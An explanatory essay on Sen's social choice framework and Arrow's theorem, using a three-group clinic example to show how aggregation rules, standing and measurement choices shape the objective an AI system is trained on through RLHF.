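# Combining conflicting preferences into one objective for an AI system: Sen's social choice framework

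## Background: why the same preferences can give different objectives

Social choice theory studies how a group can turn its members' differing preferences, votes or interests into one ranking or decision. Economists, philosophers and political scientists developed it with elections, committees and public policy in mind. Artificial intelligence researchers have taken it up more recently because they face a similar problem. Developers usually train an AI system towards a single objective, a score that training pushes upwards, but the people the system serves want different things. There is more than one way to combine their preferences into one objective. The economist Amartya Sen worked out how the available ways depend on what one may know about the people concerned.

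An *alternative* is one of the options, such as a candidate, a public policy, or one of several answers a chatbot could give. A *profile* is the full list of everyone's rankings or ratings of the alternatives, and an *aggregation rule* is a procedure that turns any profile into one collective ranking or choice. Majority voting and dictatorship are both aggregation rules; dictatorship always copies the preferences of one fixed person. Even small groups have many possible rules, and the philosopher Christian List gives a formula for counting them in *Social Choice Theory*. When three people vote on two options, there are eight possible profiles. A rule can assign each profile a win for either option or a tie, so there are 3⁸, or 6,561, different rules. Most of them are absurd, so theorists look for requirements that narrow the choice.

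*Utility* is a number for how good an alternative is for a person. When utility is *ordinal*, only the order of the numbers matters, so 20, 7 and 3 carry the same information as 3, 2 and 1. When it is *cardinal*, the sizes of the gaps matter too. Someone who rates three options at 20, 7 and 3 gains over three times as much by moving from the middle option to the best as by moving from the worst to the middle. Neither kind is enough to determine whether one person's 7 is worth as much as another's. The *Pareto principle* requires that if everyone prefers one alternative to another, the collective ranking must place the first above the second.

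### One clinic, three objectives

Suppose a clinic uses an AI system to allot appointments and can choose one of three policies for it to follow. Policy x gives the shortest average wait, y offers evening hours, and z offers home visits. The patients fall into three groups of equal size. Group 2 might be people who work during the day, and group 3 might be people who dislike going out after dark. The groups' utilities are as follows, and for now a point of utility stands for the same amount of benefit in every group.

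| Policy | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x (shortest average wait) | 20 | 1 | 5 | **26** | 100 | 1 |
| y (evening hours) | 7 | 8 | 2 | 17 | **112** | 2 |
| z (home visits) | 3 | 4 | 6 | 13 | 72 | **3** |

The *utilitarian sum* adds up the groups' utilities and picks x, mostly because group 1 gets 20 from it. The *Nash product*, named after the mathematician John Nash, multiplies the groups' gains over some benchmark. With the benchmark at zero, it picks y, because group 2 gets only 1 from x, which keeps the product for x low. *Maximin* ranks each policy by the utility of its worst-off group and picks z.

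All three calculations use the same patients, but they differ in how much a loss to one group counts against gains to the others. In a move from x to z, group 1 loses 17 points, group 2 gains 3 and group 3 gains 1. By the sum, this is a net loss of 13. By maximin, it is an improvement, because the lowest group score rises from 1 to 3. A developer could implement any of the three rules perfectly and still have to explain to a patient why they chose that one.

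The Pareto principle cannot choose between these policies. Each is the favourite of one group and the last choice of another, so the groups disagree about every pair. The principle would only rule out something like a fourth policy with utilities of 6, 7 and 1, which every group likes less than y.

Asking the groups for rankings instead of numbers may not settle the choice. Suppose group 1 ranks the policies x, y, z; group 2 ranks them y, z, x; and group 3 ranks them z, x, y. Two groups then prefer x to y, two prefer y to z, and two prefer z to x. These majority preferences form a loop, called a *majority cycle*. The *Borda count*, which here gives a policy two points for each first place and one for each second, produces a three-way tie at 3 points.

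Less evenly balanced rankings do produce winners, but the winner again depends on the rule. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example with 23 voters and three alternatives. Four voters rank them A > B > C, four A > C > B, nine B > C > A, four C > A > B, and two C > B > A. The Borda count elects C, with 25 points against 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. The ranked pairs rule resolves the majority cycle in these ballots by discarding the narrowest majority, and elects B.

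### From Borda to Sen

Jean-Charles de Borda published his count in 1781, and the Marquis de Condorcet described the majority cycle in 1785. According to List, medieval writers had already proposed similar ideas. Ramon Llull proposed voting on pairs of alternatives, and Nicolaus Cusanus proposed a variant of the Borda count. But the French mathematicians turned the study of voting methods into a discipline. They hoped to find a rational and democratic way for a group to decide, but they repeatedly encountered problems like the cycle.

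Jeremy Bentham, their contemporary in England, used a different kind of information. His utilitarianism ranks social arrangements by total utility, which requires knowing how much one person gains compared with what another loses, and ballots don't record that. Sen points out in his Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice*, that a total ignores how utility is distributed. Someone who gets less enjoyment out of income, for instance because of a handicap, would receive a smaller share of it in the ideal utilitarian world, since the money yields more utility elsewhere.

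Utilitarian economists nevertheless used such comparisons. A. C. Pigou argued in 1920 that moving money from rich to poor raises total welfare, because an extra pound is worth less to someone who already has many. In the 1930s Lionel Robbins objected that economists could verify what a single person prefers by observation or introspection, but nobody could verify a comparison between two people's satisfactions. Sen attributes to Robbins the line that every mind is inscrutable to every other mind, but Robbins was quoting W. S. Jevons, who wrote it in 1871. *The Inscrutability of the Mind* (Levy and Peart, 2016) reprints Jevons's passage.

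Robbins's own conclusion was also milder than the one his profession drew. In the extracts from his 1938 article that appear in Mises Wire's *The Problem of Measuring the Utility Gained from Taxes*, he is content for economists to go on comparing utility between people, as long as they admit that the assumption behind these comparisons, that people have equal capacities for satisfaction, has a justification "more ethical than scientific". In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, a reprint of the same article, Robbins (1997) calls the practical implications of the dispute "very slender".

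From the 1940s, many economists stopped comparing one person's welfare with another's and relied only on the Pareto principle, which can't rank two options when moving from one to the other helps some people and harms others. Kenneth Arrow criticized this approach in the Journal of Political Economy (1950). He wrote that abolishing a tax on one commodity can make everyone better off if the government also redistributes income suitably. But many redistributions would achieve this, so society needs a further principle for choosing among them.

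Arrow looked for a way to combine people's preferences without abandoning Robbins's position. He assumed that nobody can measure utility in a way that would help welfare economics, so he treated a person's ranking as a complete description of their tastes. His method was new. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* explains that Borda, Condorcet and their successors had examined how particular procedures behave, whereas Arrow began with the properties one might want and asked which procedures have them. He showed, first in an article and then in the book *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), that with three or more alternatives, only a dictatorship meets a short list of mild-looking requirements. Many readers concluded that any claim about the good of society as a whole must be arbitrary.

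Sen argues in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970) that this pessimism comes from too little information. Arrow's requirements, together with his ban on comparing people's well-being, leave only procedures that resemble voting, and votes do not show who is badly off or who stands to lose most. In the clinic example, each policy comes first in one group's ranking, second in another's and last in the third's, so a rule that treats groups and policies evenly has no basis in the rankings for choosing between them. The utilities, however, show that group 1 gains a great deal from x and group 2 gains almost nothing from it. Sen argues that people use this sort of knowledge whenever they talk about poverty, hunger or inequality, and that a formal theory can use it too. When a theory does use it, some rules meet Arrow's other requirements without a dictator. In awarding Sen the prize, the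 Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (1998) credited him with easing the pessimism that Arrow's theorem had caused.

Later theorists have mostly followed him, with reservations about how far the remedy goes. Blackorby and Bossert call richer information the most promising escape from Arrow's result. Roberts (2006) is less hopeful, arguing in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* that even when one can compare people's gains and their levels of well-being, the workable rules must still ignore a range of questions about distribution. Sen considers voting entirely natural for elections and committees but unsuitable for judging social welfare, because the result leaves out people who do not vote, and even a full turnout does not show how well different people fare compared with one another. The clinic's problem looks much more like judging social welfare, since the clinic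 is mainly deciding who will wait and for how long.

### The same problem in training a language model

Chatbot developers encountered this problem in *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). They start with a language model already trained on a large body of text and have it write several responses to the same prompt. People called *annotators* compare two responses at a time and mark the better one. The developers use these judgments to fit a *reward model*, a function that gives any response a score, and then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. The reward model is the objective here, as the sum, the product or maximin is in the clinic example.

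The usual justification for a single score is that annotators share a standard and their disagreements are noise around it. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, accept that this has worked well on tasks where people largely agree. They argue that when annotators want different things, fitting the reward model also aggregates their preferences, with hidden trade-offs. If annotators from the clinic's three groups compared the policies, their majority preferences would form a cycle. Scores can't represent a cycle, so the reward model would have to tie all three policies or put one of them on top, without anyone having chosen which.

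Condorcet's jury theorem helps separate the two situations. If jurors decide independently whether a defendant is guilty, and each is right more often than not, a majority of them is right more often than any one of them. Three jurors who are each right 60 per cent of the time reach a correct verdict 64.8 per cent of the time, and larger juries do better still. Pooling judgments is therefore a good way to reduce error when a question has a correct answer and people's mistakes are independent, conditions that List calls highly idealistic. Group 2's wish for evening hours is not a mistake, so surveying more patients will not average it out.

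Conitzer and eleven colleagues turned these concerns into a research programme in a position paper that grew out of a December 2023 workshop in Berkeley. Mishra had already connected the two fields earlier that year by applying Arrow's theorem to RLHF. The position paper lays out the questions to be answered: which people give input, about which alternatives, in what form, and how developers combine and use it. Conitzer and colleagues expect a principled treatment of these questions to bring fairer systems, better answers on matters of fact, and wider public acceptance, but the paper contains no experiment that tests this.

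Some of their questions hardly arise in an election. A ballot lists the candidates, but it is not obvious what the alternatives are for a language model. In principle they could be all the possible settings of the model's internal parameters, which nobody could rank. They could be single responses to a prompt, as in most RLHF. Or they could be probability distributions over responses, which would let a model vary its answer to a controversial question so that no side of the debate is always left out. It is also unclear what form people's input should take. Conitzer and colleagues want input that is natural for people to give, informative about their values, and usable in training. Written comments meet the first two conditions but are hard to train on, at least with the methods of 2024. Rankings of neural networks based on their parameters would be usable in training, but annotators could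 not produce them.

The clinic example is simpler than a real model in two further ways, which Halpern and colleagues emphasise. First, it has only three alternatives, and we know what every group thinks of each. A reward model learns from relatively few comparisons, made by a small number of people, and has to extend them to prompts and responses that no annotator has seen and to users who were never asked. Second, users interact with the trained language model rather than the reward model, so even if the reward model combines preferences fairly, the resulting system can still behave unfairly.

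A developer who wants to set the objective deliberately must make several decisions, and the early ones constrain the later ones. The first decisions are whose preferences count and what to measure. The clinic could ask its patients or the whole town, and could record what people want or how their health turns out. The next decision is which requirements the rule should meet, since some are incompatible. How far gains and losses are comparable between people then determines whether the clinic may add up utilities or call one group worse off than another. Only after settling this can it sensibly choose between the sum, the product and maximin, and decide how much weight to give each group. Some matters, such as whether a particular patient lets a nurse into the house, may not belong in the collective ranking at all.

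Before replacing standard RLHF, a developer needs to know what rule it already applies when annotators disagree, and then how to train a model on a different one. The developer also has to guard against people who understand the rule and may answer dishonestly to shift the result in their favor. Developers who prefer to guide a model by written principles, an approach called constitutional AI, still need a way to turn the public's views into those principles.

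## Deciding whose preferences count and what to measure

Someone had to choose the three groups of patients in the clinic's table of utilities and decide what the numbers would measure, because no aggregation rule can make those decisions. In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2020) names three decisions that every attempt to combine people's views requires: *standing* (whose views count), *measurement* (how designers find out what those views are), and *aggregation* (how designers combine them).

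Baum argues against AI researchers who hope to avoid taking ethical positions by building a system that learns society's views and acts on them. He replies that society has no single view for the system to find, because the result depends on whose views count, how they are measured and how they are combined. Designers can't leave these choices to the system either. It could ask people whose views should count, but its designers would first have to tell it whom to ask. The same problem arose when American women sought the vote, because the men who already had it decided whether to extend it.

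Baum concedes that consulting people at least reduces how far designers impose their own views. This matters more than he allows, because when a developer publishes whom it consulted and what it asked them, outsiders can object to specific choices.

### Who has standing

Besides the patients, who are the obvious people to ask, the clinic could count its staff, who would have to work the evening shifts. Suppose the staff are a fourth group, equal in weight to the others, with utilities of 4 for x (shortest average wait), 2 for y (evening hours) and 3 for z (home visits). The Nash products become 400 for x, 224 for y and 216 for z, so x replaces y as the option with the highest product, even though the patients' utilities are unchanged.

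Baum gives the example of a self-driving car that learns from its passengers how fast to travel. Driving faster saves them time, but it also causes pollution that affects other people, who have no say in the car's speed. He cites a study in which engineers' programming choices changed such a car's energy efficiency per mile by 13 per cent, which would have a large total effect across the world's traffic.

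Some of the people affected cannot answer a survey. Children under 15 make up about a quarter of humanity, and Baum thinks leaving them out may do little harm as long as their parents have a say. Leaving out future generations is riskier, because people usually value future events less than present ones. To give future generations standing, designers must choose living people as proxies and decide how much weight the proxies' votes get. Future people could vastly outnumber everyone now living, so counting one vote per person would let the proxies decide everything. Baum sees a similar problem with AI systems, if they ever merit standing, because anyone running such a system could make many copies of it.

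In RLHF, the people whose preferences count are in practice the annotators, who may not resemble the users they represent. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), Smart, Ahmed and colleagues reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 91 per cent named no particular group whose values the system should follow. Only 29 gave the number of people who rated responses. Most of those 29 used fewer than 100 raters, though one used 13,000. Smart and colleagues also quote a 2022 paper by Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, which is unusually candid in describing its training target as the preferences of "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)".

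### What a sample can establish

A developer cannot ask everyone about every issue. *Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) models this situation as a statistical problem with a population and a possibly infinite list of issues. The aggregation rule's only input is a random sample of pairs, each consisting of one issue and one person's ranking of the possible outcomes on it. From this sample, the rule must produce an answer for every issue, and the combination of answers must be feasible. For a language model, the feasible combinations are the patterns of behaviour that training can produce.

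When each issue has two possible outcomes, Qiu proves that a large enough sample is a reliable guide. Take any feasible combination of answers and find the share of sampled opinions that agree with it. With probability at least 1 − δ, that share lies within ε of the share in the whole population, for all feasible combinations at once, if the sample size is at least

(c / ε²) × V × (log V + log 1/ε + log 1/δ).

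Here c is a constant, and V is the *VC dimension*, which measures how flexible the choice is. It is the size of the largest set of issues on which the feasible combinations cover every possible pattern of yes and no. A clinic choosing among three fixed packages has a V of at most 1, because covering every pattern on two issues would take four packages. A clinic that can settle 100 yes-or-no questions separately has a V of 100 and needs more than 100 times as many opinions for the same guarantee. Halving the permitted error requires a sample slightly more than four times as large.

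So a majority rule, which picks the feasible combination that agrees with the most sampled opinions, will probably come within 2ε of the best achievable agreement. Qiu calls this agreement the population's utility, but it is narrower than utility in the clinic's table because it ignores how strongly people feel.

With three or more outcomes per issue, Qiu obtains an impossibility theorem like Arrow's. Suppose every combination of rankings is feasible. Then no rule can, with a probability that approaches certainty as the sample grows, do all of the following:

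- avoid reversing a preference that everyone shares;
- rank two outcomes without regard to how people feel about a third;
- settle on one order for any two outcomes unless the population is evenly split between them.

Qiu doesn't need to rule out dictators separately, because the model treats everyone in the sample as interchangeable. A stronger theorem covers some cases where constraints link the issues, such as when a jury refuses to punish a small theft more harshly than a large one. Collecting more opinions reduces sampling error but doesn't remove the conflict between requirements.

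The guarantees also depend on the sample coming from the population the decision is meant to serve. Suppose the clinic interviews whoever is in the waiting room on weekday mornings, and finds 55 per cent from group 1, 10 per cent from group 2, whose members are at work, and 35 per cent from group 3. In this sample, x beats y by 90 per cent to 10 and beats z by 55 to 45. The majority cycle among the three equal groups disappears, and the shortest average wait looks like the clear winner. Interviewing 10,000 such patients instead of 100 would only make the clinic more confident in the mistake. Similarly, collecting more comparisons from the same annotators only improves the estimate of what annotators want.

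### Interests and judgments

Once the clinic has decided whom to ask, it must decide what to find out about them. In his Nobel lecture, Sen treats "interpersonal comparison of what?" as the foremost practical question for anyone who wants to compare people. How the clinic measures the answer can also change it a great deal. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how people weigh the future against the present. The estimated discount rates ran from minus 6 per cent, at which people value a future gain more than a present one, to infinity, at which a future gain is worth nothing to them. Some of the spread arose because the studies asked about different things, such as money or health, but much of it seems to come from the methods.

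Baum also imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that learned from her driving would drive fast, while one that learned from her answers to a questionnaire would save fuel. She may not be confused, since her driving could reflect what suits her and her answers what she thinks drivers in general should do.

In a 1977 Econometrica article, *Social Choice Theory: A Re-examination*, Sen distinguished a person's interests, which concern how each alternative would affect her own life, from her judgment about which alternative would be best for society. Either can be expressed as a ranking, so the same aggregation rule can be applied to both, but a rule that suits one may not suit the other.

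The utilities in the clinic example record each group's interests. Suppose the members of group 1 answered as citizens instead, decided that people who struggle to leave the house have the most urgent claim, and ranked home visits (z) first, then x, then y. If groups 2 and 3 kept their rankings, a majority would prefer home visits to each of the other policies, and there would no longer be a cycle.

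The distinction between interests and judgments also affects whose preferences should count. A doctor from another town has no stake in the clinic's choice but may have a judgment worth hearing. A patient with a large stake deserves consideration even if she has poor judgment about health policy. Adding interests and judgments together risks counting some people twice, once through their own answers and again through the answers of others who sympathize with them.

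An annotator who marks a response as better may mean that she would rather receive it, that most users would, or that it follows the company's guidelines. The comparison alone doesn't show which she meant. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) criticises applied alignment methods because developers collect judgments about whether a response meets a particular norm and then treat them as overall preferences.

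### What choices and complaints leave out

Economists have often inferred what people want from what they choose, which is called *revealed preference*. Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, objected that choices are a poor guide to how well off people are. Peter and Schmid (2005), in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, explain that his argument depends on separating three motives: narrow self-interest, sympathy and commitment. If you act to stop torture because hearing about it makes you feel ill, you are acting from sympathy, and your own welfare is still involved, whereas you are acting from commitment if it doesn't make you feel any worse off but you act because you think it is wrong.

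Commitment can lead people to choose something they know is worse for them. A patient may turn down a home visit that would help her because she thinks sicker people need the nurse. An observer who takes her choice as evidence of her welfare will conclude that she is better off without the visit. If "preference" is defined as whatever a person chooses, then knowing her preferences gives no information about her welfare. Sympathy creates less trouble for orthodox theory, and Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, suggests that this is why Sen was more interested in commitment.

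Asking people how satisfied they are avoids this problem, but people who have lived with hardship for a long time often adjust their desires to what seems possible and take pleasure in small improvements. Philosophers call the results *adaptive preferences*. The adjustment spares people constant disappointment, but it also hides their hardship from anyone who measures satisfaction. Sen (1987), in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, adds that unequal arrangements often survive by "making allies out of the deprived". He discusses the observation that a typical rural Indian woman, asked about her personal welfare, might find the question unintelligible or answer by describing her family's welfare. Some scholars concluded that the idea of personal welfare did not apply in such societies. Sen disagreed, because undernourishment and disease harm a person whether or not she thinks of herself as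 having separate interests.

Sen's best-known evidence comes from Bengal in 1944, the year after a famine. In a survey that year, hardly any widows reported being in "indifferent health", but many widowers did. Sen found a similar pattern across Indian states. People in the states with the worst health care and schooling typically reported the least illness, while people in Kerala, which had some of the best, reported the most.

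Neither comparison establishes how ill people were. The widows could have been healthier than the widowers, and people in Kerala may report more illness because they see doctors who diagnose it. But the Kerala explanation also supports Sen's main point, because it means that the number of complaints depends on what people have learned to recognise and expect. Death rates are harder to attribute to differences in reporting. Sen reports that the number of women per 100 men in India fell from 97.2 in 1901 to 93.5 in 1981. If India had had the same ratio as Africa, about 30 million more women would have been alive there when he wrote. A survey of contentment could completely miss a disadvantage that large.

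### Capabilities as an alternative measure

Sen proposes recording what people are able to do and be. A *functioning* is something a person achieves, such as being well nourished, reading, or taking part in community life. A *capability* is the real opportunity to achieve it. Someone who is fasting may eat as little as someone who is starving, but could have eaten.

This differs from measuring income or other resources. The philosopher John Rawls proposed judging people's advantage by their *primary goods*, resources that are useful whatever one's aims. Sen considers this better than measuring pleasure or desire, but he points out that people differ in what they can do with the same resources. A person with an income well above the poverty line may still be badly deprived if she needs kidney dialysis. What people can do with their money also depends on where they live, how much crime or disease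 is around them, and what their neighbours consider a normal standard of living.

Measuring capabilities partly answers Robbins's objection that nobody can verify a comparison between two minds. A nurse can check whether a patient can climb bus steps without knowing anything about the patient's inner life. But the data are hard to collect. The clinic would need to know about untreated illness, mobility, travel times, and whether each patient has someone to drive them. It would also need to know what options patients had but did not use, and an appointment book doesn't record those.

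Comparisons of chatbot responses contain no facts about users' lives, so a developer would have to follow up with users after the conversation, for instance to see whether someone who asked about a disability benefit managed to claim it.

Sen accepts these limits and thinks insisting on one kind of information would be overambitious. He used incomes to study famines, because a collapse in what some groups could earn often explained starvation better than the total food supply did. The United Nations' Human Development Reports, begun under the economist Mahbub ul Haq, compare countries using observed living conditions.

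A more basic objection is that someone has to choose which capabilities to count and how much each matters. Suppose the clinic scores patients from 0 to 5 on access to treatment and on mobility. Patient A scores 5 and 3, and patient B scores 4 and 2, so A is better off than B whatever the weights. Patient C scores 2 and 5, so A is better off than C only if mobility gets less than 60 per cent of the total weight. Sen acknowledges that capabilities are too diverse to compare without evaluating them. He proposes relying on comparisons where different points of view agree, such as A against B, and accepting that others may remain unresolved. This limits the designers' discretion, but they still decide which capabilities to score.

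### Preferences as the target of alignment

Most widely used AI systems rely on the assumption that matching people's preferences also matches their values, according to IEAI (2026), an AI ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich. Smart and colleagues found the same assumption in research. Of the 94 papers they reviewed, 82 per cent used preferences as a stand-in for values, 9 per cent used principles, and 79 per cent neither defined nor described values.

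These percentages are rough. Smart and colleagues collected the papers by following citations to four influential works. Three of those works are about training systems from human feedback, so the sample favours papers that use preferences. The readers who classified the papers also disagreed fairly often. They agreed 86 per cent of the time on whether a paper relied on preferences or principles, with a kappa of 0.47 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed 75 per cent of the time on whether a paper defined values at all, with a kappa of only 0.22. They agreed just 51 per cent of the time on whether papers treated values as fixed or changing, so the finding that 53 per cent treated them as fixed deserves little weight.

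Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that the assumption is mistaken, and call the broader view behind it *preferentism*. Preferentism holds that people more or less act to maximise a utility function, and that being rational means doing so. It also holds that an AI system is aligned with one person if it satisfies her preferences, and with many people if it satisfies their preferences in aggregate. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that people construct preferences from reasons and values, and may be unable to weigh some of these on a single scale. They add that preferences change over time and with context, and that utility theory provides no basis for judging which preferences are acceptable.

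They also examine the standard formula for inferring preferences from choices. It makes the probability of choosing an option proportional to exp(βU), where U is the option's expected utility and β represents how reliably the person chooses what is best for her. If two options differ in utility by 1 and β is 1, she picks the better one 73 per cent of the time. The formula gives the same 73 per cent if the options differ by 2 and β is 0.5. Without further assumptions, we cannot tell from her choices whether she has strong preferences and chooses carelessly or has weak preferences and chooses carefully. Reversing the signs of both U and β also leaves the prediction unchanged, so the data fit someone who tends to pick what is worse for her. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that favouring simpler explanations does not reliably exclude such absurd readings.

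"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes aligning each system with standards suited to its role, which the people concerned would negotiate and agree on. A clinic's scheduling system, for example, might have to put urgent cases first and never penalise a patient for needing an interpreter. This is attractive where people want different things but can agree on standards. But somebody still has to decide who takes part in the negotiation, and participants who disagree still need a way to combine their judgments, so the proposal mostly changes what is aggregated, from preferences to judgments about standards.

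Relying on preferences has two strong advantages. Preferences are comparatively easy to observe, since a clinic can record bookings and a developer can collect thousands of comparisons. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves describe rational choice theory as "wildly successful" and as the foundation of modern economics. Following preferences also avoids *paternalism*, which means overriding what people want for their own good. If group 3 dislikes going out after dark, a designer who has read the crime statistics and thinks the streets are safe has no obvious right to ignore that preference.

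Baum notes that the choice of measure can be paternalistic. A designer who thinks people ought to save fuel can use the questionnaire instead of the driving data and still claim to be following people's views. Some AI theorists favor using the preferences people would have after long and careful reflection. Baum doubts that this reliably gives better results, citing the philosopher David Benatar, whose careful reasoning led him to conclude that having children is wrong. Designers would also have to decide whether people should reflect alone or together, and for how long.

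The case for relying on preferences is strongest when people know the options well and can easily refuse them, as with the tone or length of a chatbot's answers. It is much weaker when hardship has taught people to expect little, because satisfying their preferences may preserve the conditions that shaped those preferences. For the clinic, it would be reasonable to ask patients what they want and also to check who is going without treatment.

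### One patient under six measures

Consider a 74-year-old widow in group 3 who lives alone and has a bad hip. Last winter she turned down a home visit because she thought sicker people needed the nurse. She has since missed two blood pressure checks, and when anyone asks how she is, she says she can't complain.

| What the clinic measures | What it records for her | Policy this favours |
|---|---|---|
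| Past choices | Booked daytime appointments, declined a home visit | x |
| Ranking by her own interests | z, then x, then y | z |
| Judgment of what is best for all patients | x, then z, then y | x |
| Satisfaction | 9 out of 10 | None |
| Income | Pension above the poverty line | None |
| Capabilities | Cannot reach the clinic without help, missed two checks | z |

The clinic's table gives her group utilities of 5, 2 and 6, which fit the ranking by her own interests. If the clinic used satisfaction scores instead, it might enter about 9 for her under every policy, and she would not count as badly off under maximin.

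## Checking which requirements can hold together

Suppose the clinic asks only its patients, and only for rankings. As before, the policies are x (shortest average wait), y (evening hours) and z (home visits). Group 1 ranks them x, y, z; group 2 ranks them y, z, x; and group 3 ranks them z, x, y. Before picking an aggregation rule, the clinic can list its requirements for an acceptable rule and check whether any rule meets them all. Arrow did this for rankings in general and found that no rule could meet all the requirements on a very short list.

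### What Arrow proved

The final version of Arrow's theorem, from 1963, has four conditions, which Sen lists in his Nobel lecture:

- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule returns a ranking for every possible profile. This ranking is complete, meaning that it orders any two alternatives or declares them level. It is also transitive: if a is at least as high as b, and b at least as high as c, then a is at least as high as c.
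- *Pareto principle*: if everyone prefers a to b, the collective ranking puts a above b.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the collective order of a and b depends only on how each person orders a and b.
- *Non-dictatorship*: there is no single person whose preferences the collective ranking always follows.

No rule meets all four requirements when there are at least three alternatives and a finite number of people, at least two. With only two alternatives, majority voting meets them all.

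With three policies, majority voting fails the first condition because the clinic's majorities form a cycle in which x beats y, y beats z and z beats x. The Borda count returns a ranking, the three-way tie at 3 points, but it violates independence. Suppose the members of group 2 come to like home visits less and now rank the policies y, x, z. Nobody has changed their mind about x and y, but x now has 4 points and y still has 3.

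### Why no rule can meet all four

In the proof, a group of people is *decisive* for x over y if the collective ranking puts x above y whenever everyone in the group prefers x to y, whatever anyone else prefers. Arrow's other conditions imply that a group decisive for one pair is decisive for every pair, and that any decisive group of more than one person contains a smaller decisive group.

The first step is to show that a group's power over one pair of options spreads to other pairs. Suppose the social ranking puts x above y whenever everyone in a group G prefers x to y and everyone else prefers y to x. Take any profile in which all of G prefer x to z. Without changing anyone's order of x and z, we can move y so that the members of G rank it between x and z, while everyone else ranks it above both. The social ranking then puts x above y by assumption, and y above z by the Pareto principle,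 because everyone prefers y to z. By transitivity, x is above z. By independence, moving y doesn't affect the social order of x and z, so x is above z in the original profile too. The people outside G could have held any opinion about x and z, so G is decisive for x over z.

A similar arrangement, in which G's members rank z first, x second and y third while everyone else ranks x last, shows that G is decisive for z over y. Repeating these two steps shows that G is decisive for every pair in both directions.

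This step oddly extends a group's power from one choice to others. Suppose the clinic lets people who work during the day overrule everyone else when choosing between evening hours and a shorter average wait, because their jobs are at stake. Under Arrow's conditions, the same people can then also overrule everyone else on home visits. Sen points out that Arrow's conditions imply that a rule must ignore what the alternatives are about, although Arrow did not assume this.

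The shrinking uses the clinic's own rankings. Take any decisive group with at least two members and divide it into two parts. Give the first part the ranking x, y, z, the second part y, z, x, and everyone outside the group z, x, y. Both parts prefer y to z, so the collective ranking puts y above z. It must also place x somewhere:

- If y is above x, the second part has got its way against everyone else, because nobody outside it prefers y to x. By the spreading argument, it is decisive for every pair.
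- If x is level with y or higher, then x is above z, because y is. Only the first part prefers x to z, so the first part is decisive for every pair.

Either way, a smaller group is decisive. By the Pareto principle, all the patients together are decisive, so we can keep narrowing that group until one person is left, who is a dictator. The theorem requires a finite population because the narrowing might never reach a single person in an infinite one.

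### What it costs to give up a condition

The clinic could settle for a rule that works only on some profiles. Arrow and the economist Duncan Black began the search for profiles on which majority voting never cycles. The best-known are *single-peaked*. Suppose patients vote on whether the clinic should close at 5, 7 or 9 pm. Each patient has a favourite time and, on either side of it, likes times less the further away they are. With an odd number of patients, majority voting then gives a ranking without cycles, with the median patient's favourite time first.

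With three alternatives, single-peakedness means we can line them up so that nobody ranks the middle one last. No ordering of the clinic's three policies meets this condition, because group 1 ranks z last, group 2 ranks x last and group 3 ranks y last.

In 1969 Sen and Prasanta Pattanaik identified exactly when majority decisions are consistent. Their conditions are much looser than the earlier ones, but Sen concedes that actual preferences would often violate them. He expects the worst inconsistencies when people are dividing something up and each wants a larger share. Suppose the clinic has 12 nurse hours to split between its three groups. A split of 6, 6 and 0 loses a majority vote to 0, 7 and 5, because groups 2 and 3 both gain. That split loses to 5, 0 and 7, which loses to the original 6, 6 and 0. Sen contrasts this with public outrage at a government that fails to prevent a famine,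 where voters may largely agree. Many of a clinic's decisions are closer to dividing nurse hours than to the famine case.

It could also relax transitivity, for instance by letting x tie with both y and z even though y is above z. The shrinking argument then fails, and at least one rule without a dictator meets the remaining conditions. This rule puts one policy above another if everyone prefers it, and otherwise declares a tie. In the clinic, it produces three ties and no decision. Other such rules exist, but each gives some group of people the power to decide whenever they all agree, and gives every member of that group a veto.

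Many voting methods give up independence instead. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that the Borda count keeps the Pareto principle but can go against majorities. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five annotators. Two rank three responses A, B, C, and the other three rank them C, A, B. C beats each of the others by three votes to two, but A wins under Borda with 7 points to C's 6 and B's 2. Without B, C would win under Borda, so including B changes the winner even though all five annotators rank B below A.

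A defender of Borda can reply that B's position is informative, because putting B between A and C may mean that the first two annotators care more about the difference between A and C than the other three do. But B may be between them only because somebody happened to put it on the list. Standard RLHF has the same weakness. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which training favours one of two answers, then favours the other once the comparisons include more alternatives. So a developer can change which answer wins by changing which responses it shows to annotators.

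Finally, the clinic could collect more than rankings and compare utilities between groups. This is Sen's own solution, and the next section explains it.

### Why an impossibility is always close by

Theorists tried many variations on Arrow's conditions and kept finding new impossibilities, which made the subject look hopeless. Sen replies that we should expect this even if the subject is sound. When many rules meet a set of requirements, we add more requirements to choose between them until one rule is left. Adding one more requirement that this rule fails then produces an impossibility.

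For example, suppose we require that a change which lowers total utility never counts as an improvement. Only the sum meets this requirement; the Nash product and maximin do not. If we also require that raising the lowest group's utility always counts as an improvement, none of the three rules meets both requirements, because the sum doesn't count the move from x to z as an improvement. This doesn't make the sum incoherent, because the two requirements express different views about fairness, and the clinic has to choose between them.

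Sen's argument removes one reason for pessimism, the large number of impossibility theorems, but it does not show which of Arrow's conditions to reject. Sen says that requires judging how reasonable each condition is for the decision at hand.

### What follows for AI systems

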